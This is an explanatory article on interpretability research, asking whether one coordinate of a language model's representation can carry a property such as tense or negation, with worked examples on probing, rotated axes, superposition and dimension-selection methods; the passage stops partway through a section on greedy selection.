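# Can a single dimension of a language model's representation carry a whole linguistic property? Reduced-dimension probes, ablation and confounds

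## What it means for one dimension to carry a property

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict words. It represents each word as a long list of numbers, and a good deal of grammar can be recovered from those numbers. For example, a simple classifier can often identify whether a verb is past or present from its list alone. Belinkov's (2021) review of this method, *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to two studies from 2015. Most research since then has tested whether a property is encoded anywhere in the list. A smaller line of research examines where it is encoded, and in particular whether a property such as tense, negation or grammatical number can be encoded in just one of the hundreds or thousands of numbers.

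Some papers link a property to a single number in a model's representation. In *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, Karwa and Singh (2025) compared pairs of sentences such as "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful". In BERT, a Google language model from 2018, the strongest marker of negation was the number in position 544 of the 768 in its representation, with an importance score of 0.9987 out of 1. If that number carries negation, an engineer could read, monitor or overwrite it and leave the other 767 alone. If it carries only part of negation, or a copy that has no effect on the model's output, reading it will fail on some sentences and overwriting it may do nothing.

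### From a sentence to a vector

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks each token up in a table and gets a starting vector, an ordered list of *d* numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as two additions. An attention block gathers information from the vectors of other tokens and adds the result to the token's own vector. A feed-forward block then transforms what is there and adds its result too:

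x′ = x + attention(x, other tokens)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

The vector's length *d* stays the same from layer to layer while its values change. The word "bank" starts from the same table entry in every sentence, but a few layers later its values can differ depending on whether the sentence is about rivers or money.

A token's *representation* at a given layer is its vector at that layer, and a *dimension* is one coordinate of these vectors, such as the number at position 544 in each. The standard small BERT has 12 layers and 768 dimensions, so a sentence of twenty tokens produces 20 × 12 × 768 = 184,320 numbers. Current models are much bigger, and the Pro version of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 61 layers and 7,168 dimensions, but much of the research on single dimensions uses BERT. Terminology varies between papers. Many call a dimension a "neuron", while Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron"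 only for the values inside the feed-forward block and "unit" or "dimension" for everything else.

A verb's own vector is the natural place to look for its tense, but to study a property of the whole sentence, such as its length, researchers need one vector per sentence. They usually get one by *mean pooling*, which averages the token vectors in each dimension. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) describes this as the most widely used method, and Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, apply it to BERT's final layer to get 768 numbers per sentence. Alternatives include using the first or last token's vector. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) compared several pooling methods for its own model and got the best results with mean pooling.

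Pooling affects how strongly a property appears in a dimension. If dimension 544 jumps only at the token "not" in a ten-token sentence, averaging the token vectors shrinks the jump to a tenth of its size. Attention can reduce this dilution by carrying the negation into the vectors of neighbouring words. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared pooling rules across 17 concepts and three models, with everything else held fixed. The last token's vector averaged 0.764 and the best rule 0.780, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap was wider on concepts of medium difficulty, between 0.042 and 0.113. Any finding about dimension 544 is therefore specific to the model, layer and pooling rule used.

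### Reading a property with a linear probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property from the representation. The commonest kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, called the bias:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈ + b

The probe predicts "past" if the score is above zero and "present" otherwise. To train it, a researcher runs a few thousand labelled sentences through the language model, stores the vectors, and adjusts the weights and bias until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. A common version, logistic regression, converts the score into a probability of "past", 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and penalises low probabilities for the correct label. The language model doesn't change during training.

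A probe is judged by its score on held-out sentences, which were not used in training, because a probe with 769 adjustable numbers can fit chance patterns in its training sentences that won't recur in new ones.

When the probe uses a single dimension h, its formula reduces to w·h + b, which sets a cut-off on h. With w = 4 and b = −2, for example, the probe predicts "past" whenever h is above 0.5. Claims that one dimension carries a two-way property often mean only that some cut-off separates the two values well.

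Some researchers use more flexible probes, usually small neural networks, which can pick up patterns that a weighted sum misses. However, a better score from these probes is harder to interpret. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which probed BERT and newer models for word identity and inflection, attributes some of the extra signal from non-linear probes to memorisation.

*What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard set of properties to probe for in sentence representations. Its ten tasks use sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books. Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, with each answer equally common. The last column of the table below gives the accuracy for a simple sentence vector, the average of the fastText vectors of the sentence's words. A word has the same fastText vector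 in every sentence.

| Task | What the probe has to tell | Possible answers | Accuracy from averaged word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | How many words, in bands | 6 | 66.6% |
| Word content | Which of 1,000 chosen words the sentence contains | 1,000 | 91.6% |
| Tree depth | How deeply the phrases nest | 8 | 37.1% |
| Top constituents | Which sequence of main phrases makes up the sentence | 20 | 68.1% |
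| Bigram shift | Whether two adjacent words have changed places | 2 | 50.8% |
| Tense | Whether the main verb is past or present | 2 | 89.1% |
| Subject number | Whether the main subject is singular or plural | 2 | 82.1% |
| Object number | The same for the direct object | 2 | 79.8% |
| Semantic odd man out | Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | 2 | 54.2% |
| Coordination inversion | Whether two joined clauses have changed places | 2 | 54.8% |

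Averaging discards word order, so it makes sense that accuracy on detecting swapped words is about chance. The 89 per cent accuracy for tense is more surprising, because the average doesn't mark which verb is the main one. Conneau and colleagues attribute it to redundancy, since in 95.2 per cent of the tense test sentences the main verb's tense is also the majority tense of the sentence.

### Sufficient, exclusive, used

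"This dimension carries tense" can mean at least three things, and they come apart.

A dimension is *sufficient* if a probe given only this number predicts the property about as well as a probe given the whole vector. It is *exclusive* if a probe given all the other numbers can't predict the property. It is *used* if changing the number changes only that property in the model's output. For example, Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, changed sets of dimensions to alter tense. They counted it as a success when "makes" became "made", but not when it became "prepared", because that changes more than tense.

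In a toy model, dimensions 1 and 2 both hold +1 for past tense and −1 for present, and the later layers compute their output from dimension 2 only. Dimension 1 is sufficient, since a cut-off at zero classifies the tense of every sentence correctly. It isn't exclusive, because dimension 2 holds the same values, and it isn't used. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses the same two-copy layout to explain why deleting one copy doesn't show whether the model needed the property at all.

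It is easy to construct a dimension that is exclusive but meets neither of the other two conditions. Let dimension 2 hold the number of words in the sentence, and let dimension 1 hold that number plus 1 for past or minus 1 for present. Subtracting dimension 2 from dimension 1 gives the tense exactly. If past and present sentences have the same distribution of lengths, removing dimension 1 removes all information about tense, so dimension 1 is exclusive. But tense is hard to predict from dimension 1 alone, because a value of 12 could mean a past sentence of 11 words or a present one of 13. If all lengths from 5 to 28 words are equally common, the best single cut-off on dimension 1 predicts tense correctly about 54 per cent of the time. Dimension 1 is also unused if the later layers don't depend on it.

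A model can use a dimension that is neither sufficient nor exclusive. Suppose nine dimensions each hold +1 or −1 and each match the tense in 80 per cent of sentences, with independent errors. The model adds them up and follows the majority, which is right about 98 per cent of the time. A single dimension isn't sufficient, because it reaches only 80 per cent on its own, and it isn't exclusive, because the other eight still reach about 97 per cent without it. The model still uses it, because flipping it changes the model's choice whenever the other eight split evenly, which happens in about one sentence in 22.

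In real models too, a probe can read a property that the model makes little use of. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on BERT to tell where phrases begin. The probes were right 85 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 59 per cent for always giving the more common answer. The researchers then removed 36 directions (weighted combinations of dimensions) from the vectors, which lowered the probes' accuracy to that baseline. BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.00 to 94.21 per cent. In a second setting, where BERT had to predict words hidden from it, a similar removal lowered accuracy by about 0.8 of a percentage point, so calling the information "unused" there would be slightly too strong. Agarwal found a related gap when steering a model. The pooling rules whose vectors best separated passages with a concept from passages without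 it had almost no effect on how much of the concept appeared in the steered model's text.

Each claim therefore needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Result in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Train a probe on this dimension alone | Held-out score close to that of a probe on the whole vector |
| Exclusive | Delete the dimension and train a new probe on all the others | Held-out score no better than guesswork |
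| Used | Change the dimension inside the running model | The output changes in this property and little else, and the same change to random dimensions does less |

The probe in the second row has to be a new one, trained after the dimension is deleted. An old probe that relied on that dimension will fail because its input is missing, even if another dimension holds a copy of the same information.

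By these standards the result for dimension 544 is fairly modest. Karwa and Singh's importance score combines three measures, with 60 per cent of the weight on a statistical test of whether the dimension's value shifts consistently from one sentence of a pair to the other. With a thousand pairs, a small but regular shift can score very well on that test even when the values for negated and plain sentences overlap heavily, so a high score doesn't establish sufficiency. Thirteen dimensions, including 544, scored 0.8 or higher for negation, so exclusivity looks unlikely. Comparing stored vectors also can't show whether the model uses the dimension.

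### The whole property

A paper with "tense" in its title may cover only some aspects of tense, so a dimension could pass all three tests on one dataset and still carry only part of the property.

Whether one dimension can carry a property depends partly on how many values the property has. Tense has two for Conneau and colleagues, past and present. Grammatical person has three in most languages, and case has up to 32 in the annotation scheme used in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020). One dimension can in principle hold three values if they fall in order, with first person low, second in the middle and third high, so that a probe can separate them with two cut-offs. Such an ordering is less likely to occur by chance when there are more values. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that two BERT dimensions largely separate past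 from present in English, but across 36 languages and all the attributes they tried, BERT needed around 35 dimensions on average. They also dropped any value with fewer than 100 different words in their data, so their results for Spanish tense, for example, exclude the future.

The types of sentence tested also matter. A dimension that held only the majority tense of a sentence's verbs could be right about 95 per cent of the time on the tense task, because the main verb nearly always has that tense. It would fail on "He says that she left and never called", where the main verb is present and the other two are past. Similarly, a dimension that responds to the word "not" may not respond to the negation in "Nobody came".

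If "walked" appears in both the training and the test sentences, a probe can succeed by recognising that word. In their tasks for tense, subject number and object number, Conneau and colleagues made sure no target word form appeared in both sets, so a good score must come from something that past-tense verbs, or plural nouns, share.

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) sets explicit criteria for whether a single direction encodes a broader property, grammaticality. The study takes the difference between the average vectors of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and applies this direction across 25 models. To count as encoding grammaticality, the direction has to work on kinds of grammatical error other than the ones it came from and fail on properties that merely correlate with grammaticality.

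## Dimensions, directions and the choice of axes

The grammaticality study looked for a direction, which is a weighted combination of dimensions, while Karwa and Singh's result for negation concerns a single dimension. A property found in either can be described as being "in one dimension", because projecting a vector onto a direction also gives one number. But any property that a linear probe can predict has a direction, even though it may not have a matching dimension.

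### Every linear probe finds a direction

The 768 weights of a linear probe for BERT define a direction in the same space as BERT's vectors. The probe's weighted sum measures how far a vector lies along that direction, and nothing at right angles to it affects the sum. A linear probe for a two-valued property therefore uses only one direction, whether it predicts well or badly. Saying that "one direction predicts tense with 95 per cent accuracy" is the same as saying that a linear probe reaches 95 per cent.

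That direction would coincide with a native axis, one of the model's own coordinates, only if 767 of the 768 weights were zero. This is very unlikely to happen by chance. A random direction in 768 dimensions typically makes an angle of about 83 degrees with the nearest axis, so it is nearly perpendicular to all of them.

The idea that models store properties as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write a model's vector as a sum:

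h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

In a linear representation, each feature of the input has a fixed direction, which is multiplied by the feature's strength in the current text, and the results are added together. One reason to expect this format is that most of a network's computation consists of weighted sums, so a later layer can pick up a feature in a single step. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same format from a simplified mathematical model of how language models learn to predict words. Neither argument implies that the directions lie along the coordinate axes.

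"Direction" can also mean either the direction the vector moves when a property changes or the direction a probe uses to read that property. In the earlier toy model, dimension 1 mixed tense with sentence length, and dimension 2 held length alone. Changing the tense moves the vector along axis 1 only, but a probe has to subtract dimension 2 to read the tense, so its direction is diagonal. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes a similar distinction by separating the linear representation hypothesis into the claim that the vector is a sum of feature directions and the claim that a linear probe can recover each feature's strength. The paper shows that the second is a stronger requirement.

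Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that stretching or skewing the coordinates changes the two arrows differently, so they can match in one coordinate system and differ in another. A pure rotation changes both in the same way, so rotations are a fair way to test whether the axes matter.

### The same signal on rotated axes

Suppose past-tense sentences average +2 on one axis of a model's representation and present-tense sentences average −2, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The two tenses are equally common, and every other axis contains only independent noise of the same size. A cut-off at zero on the first axis classifies tense correctly 97.7 per cent of the time, because an error requires noise of more than two standard deviations towards the other tense.

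Rotating the first two axes by 45 degrees leaves the sentences where they are, with the same distances between them, but each new axis captures only part of the difference between the classes. The class means on each are ±2/√2, or about ±1.41, and the noise is as large as before. A cut-off on either new axis therefore classifies 92.1 per cent of the sentences correctly. Spreading the signal evenly over *k* axes leaves class means of ±2/√k on each.

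| Axes sharing the signal | Class means on each axis | Accuracy from one axis | Accuracy from a full linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 2 | ±1.41 | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| 10 | ±0.63 | 73.6% | 97.7% |
| 100 | ±0.20 | 57.9% | 97.7% |
| 768 | ±0.07 | 52.9% | 97.7% |

The full probe is as accurate when the property is spread over all 768 axes as when it lies on one, because it can add the axes up. The small shifts sum to 55.4, while the independent noise partly cancels and grows only to 27.7, so the signal is still twice the noise. We therefore can't tell the two cases apart from the full probe's accuracy. A probe restricted to ten axes would be only 59 per cent accurate when the property is spread over all of them.

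A random rotation wouldn't spread the signal quite so evenly. Some axes would carry more of it by chance, and the best of the 768 would typically reach about 59 per cent by itself. Searching all the axes for the best one will find some signal even when the axes are arbitrary, so a fair comparison has to run the same search on rotated axes.

### Why the axes might be arbitrary

The vector that runs through a model, with each block adding its result, is called the residual stream. This is where BERT's dimension 544 sits. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) set out why its coordinates should have no special meaning. Every block multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights before doing anything else, and multiplies its own result by another matrix before adding it back:

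block(x) = W_out · σ(W_in · x)

Here σ is the non-linear step inside the block. If we rotate the stream with a matrix Q and replace W_in with W_in·Qᵀ, the inside of the block receives the same numbers as before, because Qᵀ undoes the rotation. If we also replace W_out with Q·W_out, the block's output returns to the stream in rotated form. When we make the corresponding changes to every block, the input table and the output layer, the model makes the same predictions with different coordinates.

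Engineers rely on this to compress models. *SliceGPT* (2024) rotates the residual stream before deleting parts of it, and *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models so that they run well with 4-bit numbers. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one complication. Some models, including BERT, use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, and this average depends on the axes. *SliceGPT* avoids the problem by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights.

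If rotating the axes doesn't change the output, a statement about dimension 544 seems to be about how the model is written down. Yao and colleagues hold that a quantity is a property of the parameters, not of the model, if rewriting the parameters can change it without changing the model's function. For example, two copies of BERT could give identical answers to every question while only one of them had a negation dimension. This is correct, but it leaves open whether training produces all these equivalent copies equally often. If training tends to align properties with the axes, the dimensions of the models people use could still be informative.

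A second argument for arbitrary axes is that a model may have to represent more features than it has dimensions. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*. In toy experiments, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network represented all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon.

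When a network represents five features in two dimensions as a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also shows up at 31 per cent strength on each neighbour. This interference is tolerable if the features rarely occur together. Garg and colleagues showed that if at most *k* of *m* features are present at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for linear probes to read every feature. With *k* fixed, doubling the dimensions is enough to square the number of features.

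A model with many more features than axes can't give each feature its own axis, so superposition would explain why many units are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, which reviews the history of the idea, mentions a 2020 study in which neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. But polysemantic units don't prove superposition, because rotated axes would produce them too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

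Superposition also doesn't rule out a dedicated dimension for any particular property. Tense and number are present in most English sentences, which makes them more like the features that got perpendicular directions in the toy experiment than like the rare ones. But a property can have its own direction without that direction lining up with a coordinate axis.

### What could make an axis special

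The rotation argument fails inside the feed-forward block, or MLP, because the non-linear step acts on each number separately. This step often replaces negative numbers with zero, which turns the pair (3, −3) into (3, 0). But rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (4.24, 0), which the step leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −3) again. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call a set of axes that affects the result in this way a *privileged basis*. It can make features more likely to line up with single neurons, though they may not do so.

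Researchers tested this earlier in vision networks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) found that images that strongly activated a random direction looked about as coherent as those that strongly activated a single unit. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, found the opposite with a more systematic measure. They compared each of the 256 units in one layer with a large set of labelled visual concepts and counted how many distinct concepts matched at least one unit. After a random rotation, the count fell by 80 per cent, although the rotated layer contained the same information.

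Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that would keep verbs agreeing with their subjects while all other units stayed at their average values. They needed about a hundredth as many units when they used neurons inside the MLP as when they used the dimensions of the MLP's output. A better method for ranking the neurons gave nearly perfect results with about 200 of them, which is a small set for a model of this size but far more than one neuron for grammatical number.

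None of this applies directly to dimension 544, because the MLP's output passes through another matrix before reaching the residual stream, and the stream itself has no such coordinate-by-coordinate step. But the stream's axes are unusual too. In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 dimensions with extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature would be spread across all *d* axes, with a share of roughly 1/√d on each, and extreme values would be very rare.

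The researchers measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for bell-shaped data and higher when a few values are extreme. The model's vectors had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. To find the cause, the researchers first replaced LayerNorm with a version that doesn't depend on the axes, but the extreme values remained. They next considered rounding errors, but rotating all the weights of the finished model barely changed its performance. Finally, they trained new models with random rotations between the stream and the blocks. These models learned just as well, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream.

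Adam, the usual algorithm for adjusting weights during training, scales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient, the number that indicates how the weight should change. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Plain gradient descent moves the first weight three times as far as the second, but Adam's first step moves both equally far. If the axes were rotated so that the gradient pointed along one of them, Adam's first step would follow the gradient exactly. Adam's path through training therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of plain gradient descent.

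Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, tested whether Adam causes the extreme values by training the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (the amount above 3) rose above 100. With gradient descent it stayed near zero, although that run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same performance. This is good evidence that Adam causes the extreme values, at least in small models. But a dimension with extreme values need not carry tense or negation, so the experiment doesn't show that linguistic properties line up with the axes.

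### How informative the native axes are

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested that question directly. They took 12 models from six families: four sizes of GPT-2, three of Mamba, two of LLaMA-3.2, and one each of Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Pythia. The largest has 3 billion parameters. For each sentence they averaged the token vectors in the residual stream, leaving out the first token and sometimes the last, because these had enormous values that inflated the results.

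Their matching score works in two steps. For a target such as "this sentence is grammatical", they search all the model's dimensions for the one that correlates best with the target on training sentences. They then measure the correlation of that one dimension with the target on held-out sentences. They calculated this score on three sets of axes:

- the native axes
- randomly rotated axes, averaged over ten rotations
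- the best axes they could find, by training a rotation to raise the score as far as possible.

The native axes should do no better than random axes if they are arbitrary, and as well as the best axes if each property has its own dimension.

The targets included other language models, brain scans and linguistic features. Three of the feature sets consist of minimal pairs, in which one member is well-formed or sensible and the other isn't. The other two are people's ratings of words, such as how strongly a word evokes sight or smell, or how pleasant it is.

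| Target | Material | Native minus random | Models favouring native axes | Score on the best axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endings on invented words | 998 pairs | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Syntax | 12,000 pairs | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Word categories ("caterpillars, and other insects/gems") | 551 pairs | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Perceptual ratings | 13,372 words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
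| Emotional ratings | 13,372 words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The native axes did slightly better than the random ones on every target. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a gap of 0.018 in correlation corresponds to about one percentage point of accuracy. The syntax figure is an average over 12 kinds of construction, with gaps from 0.003 to 0.045, eight of which were statistically significant. The gaps seemed larger for constructions that affect the form of a word, such as agreement and irregular verbs, than for those that depend only on sentence structure. This fits the idea that tense and number are better candidates for single dimensions than more abstract properties. But the targets here were whether a sentence is well-formed, and a dimension that detects agreement errors does not necessarily distinguish singular from plural.

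The comparison between models gave a similar result. For each dimension of one model, the researchers looked for the best-matching dimension of another. The average correlation was 0.27 on native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and it was higher on native axes in all 12 comparisons. For the brain scans of people reading 627 sentences, rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other.

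The best axes scored well above the native ones for every model and every target. This is not very surprising for a yes-or-no target, because the trained rotation only has to align one axis with the direction a linear probe would use. A high score therefore mainly confirms that directions are easy to find. The researchers also found a single rotation that worked almost as well for all the feature tasks at once as separate rotations did. However, these tasks have only 23 targets in total, far fewer than the 768 axes in even the smallest model, and a single rotation couldn't do the same for thousands of features.

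The other two experiments concern how the native axes differ from randomly rotated ones, and when the difference arises. In the first, de Varda and colleagues trained linear probes on all dimensions and measured how unevenly the weights were distributed. In every model, the weights were concentrated on fewer dimensions with native axes than with rotated ones. The small advantage of the single best dimension therefore accompanies a wider tendency for a few dimensions to carry a disproportionate share of the weight.

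Second, they followed five sizes of Pythia through training, comparing pairs of models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data. Before training, the advantage of the native axes was 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero. By the end it was 0.014, and most of the growth came after about step 30,000 of 143,000. The advantage is therefore mostly learned rather than built into the architecture.

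The cause is uncertain. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that hard tasks have few good solutions and so push separate networks towards the same individual units. De Varda and colleagues read this argument as covering MLP neurons but not the residual stream. They suggest that Adam may link the two, since a dimension of the stream could take on the response pattern of a few MLP neurons if it gets most of its input from them.

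The apparently contrary evidence in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) shows that dimension 200 in one model has no special relation to dimension 200 in another. It leaves open whether dimension 200 has a close counterpart under a different number, which is what the matching score tests for. McCann took nine existing versions of Pythia-70m with different random starts and calculated the rotation that best maps one version's vectors onto another's. By a standard measure, these rotations were as far from no rotation as random ones would be, to within 0.1 per cent, but shuffling the order of the axes would give almost the same distance.

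De Varda and colleagues call the native axes "partially canonical". Rotating these axes consistently lowers the scores, which counts against the view that they are arbitrary, but other axes do much better, which counts against the expectation that each property has its own dimension. A search through BERT's own dimensions is therefore reasonable, but the dimension it finds, in this case 544, may be a poor substitute for the best direction.

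### Units that respond to several things

A polysemantic unit, which responds to several properties, can still be informative about one of them. Suppose a unit's value is the sum of a tense term (+2 for past, −2 for present), a sentence-type term (+1 for questions, −1 for statements) and the same noise as before. Tense and sentence type vary independently, and questions and statements are equally common. A cut-off at zero gets the tense right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for an axis with an even share of a spread-out signal. The unit is less informative about sentence type, which a cut-off at 2 identifies correctly 67 per cent of the time.

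Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a case of this in real models. They looked for MLP neurons that could detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The chosen neurons had an average AUC of 0.988. (AUC is the probability that a random text with the phrase scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 means no information.) But the text that activated each chosen neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase.

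## Probes that see only a few dimensions

De Varda and colleagues tested only the best single dimension in the model for each property. A reduced-dimension probe can also use two, ten or fifty dimensions, and plotting its accuracy against the number of dimensions suggests how concentrated the property is. If accuracy is still rising after three hundred dimensions, a small set of dimensions is unlikely to be sufficient.

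The hard part is choosing the dimensions, because BERT's 768 dimensions form 2⁷⁶⁸ subsets, far too many to test. Every method therefore takes a shortcut, and the number of dimensions it selects depends partly on the shortcut.

### Ranking the dimensions

The simplest reduced-dimension probe is a cut-off on one dimension. A researcher can fit a cut-off for each of the 768 dimensions on training sentences and then measure the accuracy of the best one on held-out sentences. This directly tests whether one dimension is enough to predict the property. However, a single cut-off misses a dimension in which past-tense sentences have intermediate values and present-tense sentences have high or low ones.

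To study larger sets, a researcher can rank all the dimensions by some score, train a probe on the top one, then on the top two, and continue until accuracy levels off. Karwa and Singh did this with their sentence pairs. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote 1,000 pairs for each of nine properties, such as "The bird flew away" and "A bird flew away" for definiteness, or "The car is red" and "The car could be red" for factuality. A tenth set paired unrelated sentences as a control. For each property, they scored every dimension with three measures:

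- The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes the difference between the two sentences of each pair, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the large ones mostly have the same sign. A smaller p-value gives a higher score.
- Mutual information measures how much a dimension's value, sorted into ten equally filled bins, reveals about which sentence of the pair it came from.
- Recursive feature elimination trains a logistic regression on all dimensions, drops those with the smallest weights and trains again, until 20 remain. The survivors score the size of their weight and the others score zero.

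Karwa and Singh rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and combined them:

importance = 0.6 × Wilcoxon + 0.2 × mutual information + 0.2 × surviving weight

They then added dimensions in order of importance until a logistic regression reached 95 per cent of its accuracy with the full vector.

| Property | Top importance score in BERT | Accuracy from all of BERT's dimensions | Dimensions needed in BERT | Dimensions needed in GPT-2 |
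|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definiteness | 1.000 | 94.5% | 25 | 1 |
| Negation | 0.999 | 99.3% | 11 | 6 |
| Polarity ("passed"/"failed") | 0.995 | 97.8% | 8 | 28 |
| Factuality | 0.974 | 99.8% | 4 | 1 |
| Voice | 0.972 | 100% | 30 | 1 |
| Tense | 0.941 | 99.8% | 11 | 76 |
| Quantity ("two"/"several") | 0.932 | 100% | 9 | 8 |
| Intensifier | 0.891 | 99.3% | 19 | 4 |
| Synonym | 0.875 | 74.0% | 392 | 26 |

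The top-ranked dimension for a property is not necessarily sufficient on its own. BERT's dimension 180 has a perfect score for definiteness, so it must have ranked first on all three measures, yet even the top 24 dimensions together fell short of the target of about 90 per cent accuracy. Factuality has a lower top score but needed only four dimensions.

Part of the reason is that the rescaled score measures a dimension relative to the others, which may all be weak. In the control set, where a probe on the full vector was right only 52 per cent of the time, the top dimension still scored 0.37.

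The Wilcoxon test can also give a strong result for small but regular shifts, which may be of little use to a probe. Suppose a dimension's value depends mostly on the topic of the sentence, with a standard deviation of 1, and the word "the" adds 0.2. Both sentences of a pair have the same topic, so every pair shifts by 0.2 and the test result is as strong as it can be. But a probe classifies one sentence at a time, and the best cut-off on this dimension would be right only 54 per cent of the time. Adding dimensions that track the topic would help, even if they held no information about definiteness, because the probe could then subtract the topic's effect.

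GPT-2 gives better evidence that one dimension can be enough. Probes using a single dimension reached at least 95 per cent accuracy for factuality and voice, and at least 91 per cent for definiteness. But voice needed 30 dimensions in BERT and 263 in MPNet.

These counts are also quite rough. With 400 test sentences, an accuracy near 95 per cent has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a count could easily change by several dimensions with different test sentences. Scoring each dimension separately also ignores overlap. If the two highest-ranked dimensions are near-copies, the method adds both, although the second contributes almost nothing. The probe's 74 per cent accuracy on synonyms is also odd, because neither sentence in a pair such as "calming" and "soothing" has a fixed place, so there is no real property to find. The result suggests that Gemini ordered the words in some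 regular way.

### Letting the probe choose

LASSO, or L1-regularised regression, selects dimensions while it trains the probe. It adds a penalty to the usual measure of error:

error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₇₆₈|)

The LASSO penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. Moving a weight from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.01λ to the penalty, so the weight stays at zero unless the move reduces the error by more than that. The more common L2 penalty uses squared weights, so the same move adds only 0.0001λ, and almost every dimension with any useful information keeps a small weight. Raising λ in LASSO leaves fewer dimensions, so a researcher can adjust it until, say, ten remain. LASSO also shrinks the weights of those ten, so researchers usually then train a new probe on the ten dimensions without the penalty.

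Unlike a simple ranking, LASSO accounts for overlap between dimensions. When two dimensions are near-copies, it tends to keep one and drop the other, so a zero weight doesn't mean that a dimension is uninformative. Unless the researcher first gives all dimensions the same spread, LASSO also favours those with large values, because they need only small weights.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, applied LASSO to six models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. They took 50,000 sentences from news articles and books and made an ungrammatical version of each by inserting words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. For each sentence, they joined the last token's vectors from all layers into one vector, which has about 131,000 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B. At the strictest setting, LASSO kept 0.01 per cent of these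 numbers, or about ten dimensions, with roughly four in the smallest model and 16 in the largest.

On BLiMP, a set of 67,000 minimal pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself", the resulting probes worked well compared with probes that used every dimension of the best layer, even though these errors are much subtler than shuffled or missing words. But the probes that used every dimension had only modest AUCs, between 0.71 and 0.79.

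The ten dimensions also came from many layers, with the highest concentration in the last. The number at position 50 of the residual stream may change little from one layer to the next, but LASSO treats its value at each layer as a separate dimension. The result is good evidence that a few numbers from across a model can indicate grammaticality, but it doesn't locate grammaticality in ten coordinates of one layer.

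### A probe that needs no retraining

Greedy selection chooses each dimension by how much it adds to those already chosen. It starts with the best single dimension, tries adding each of the others, keeps the best pair, and repeats. An ordinary probe must be retrained for every trial, because a dimension's best weight depends on which other dimensions the probe uses. Choosing 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions would mean training 37,175 probes (768 + 767 + … + 719) for one property in one language.

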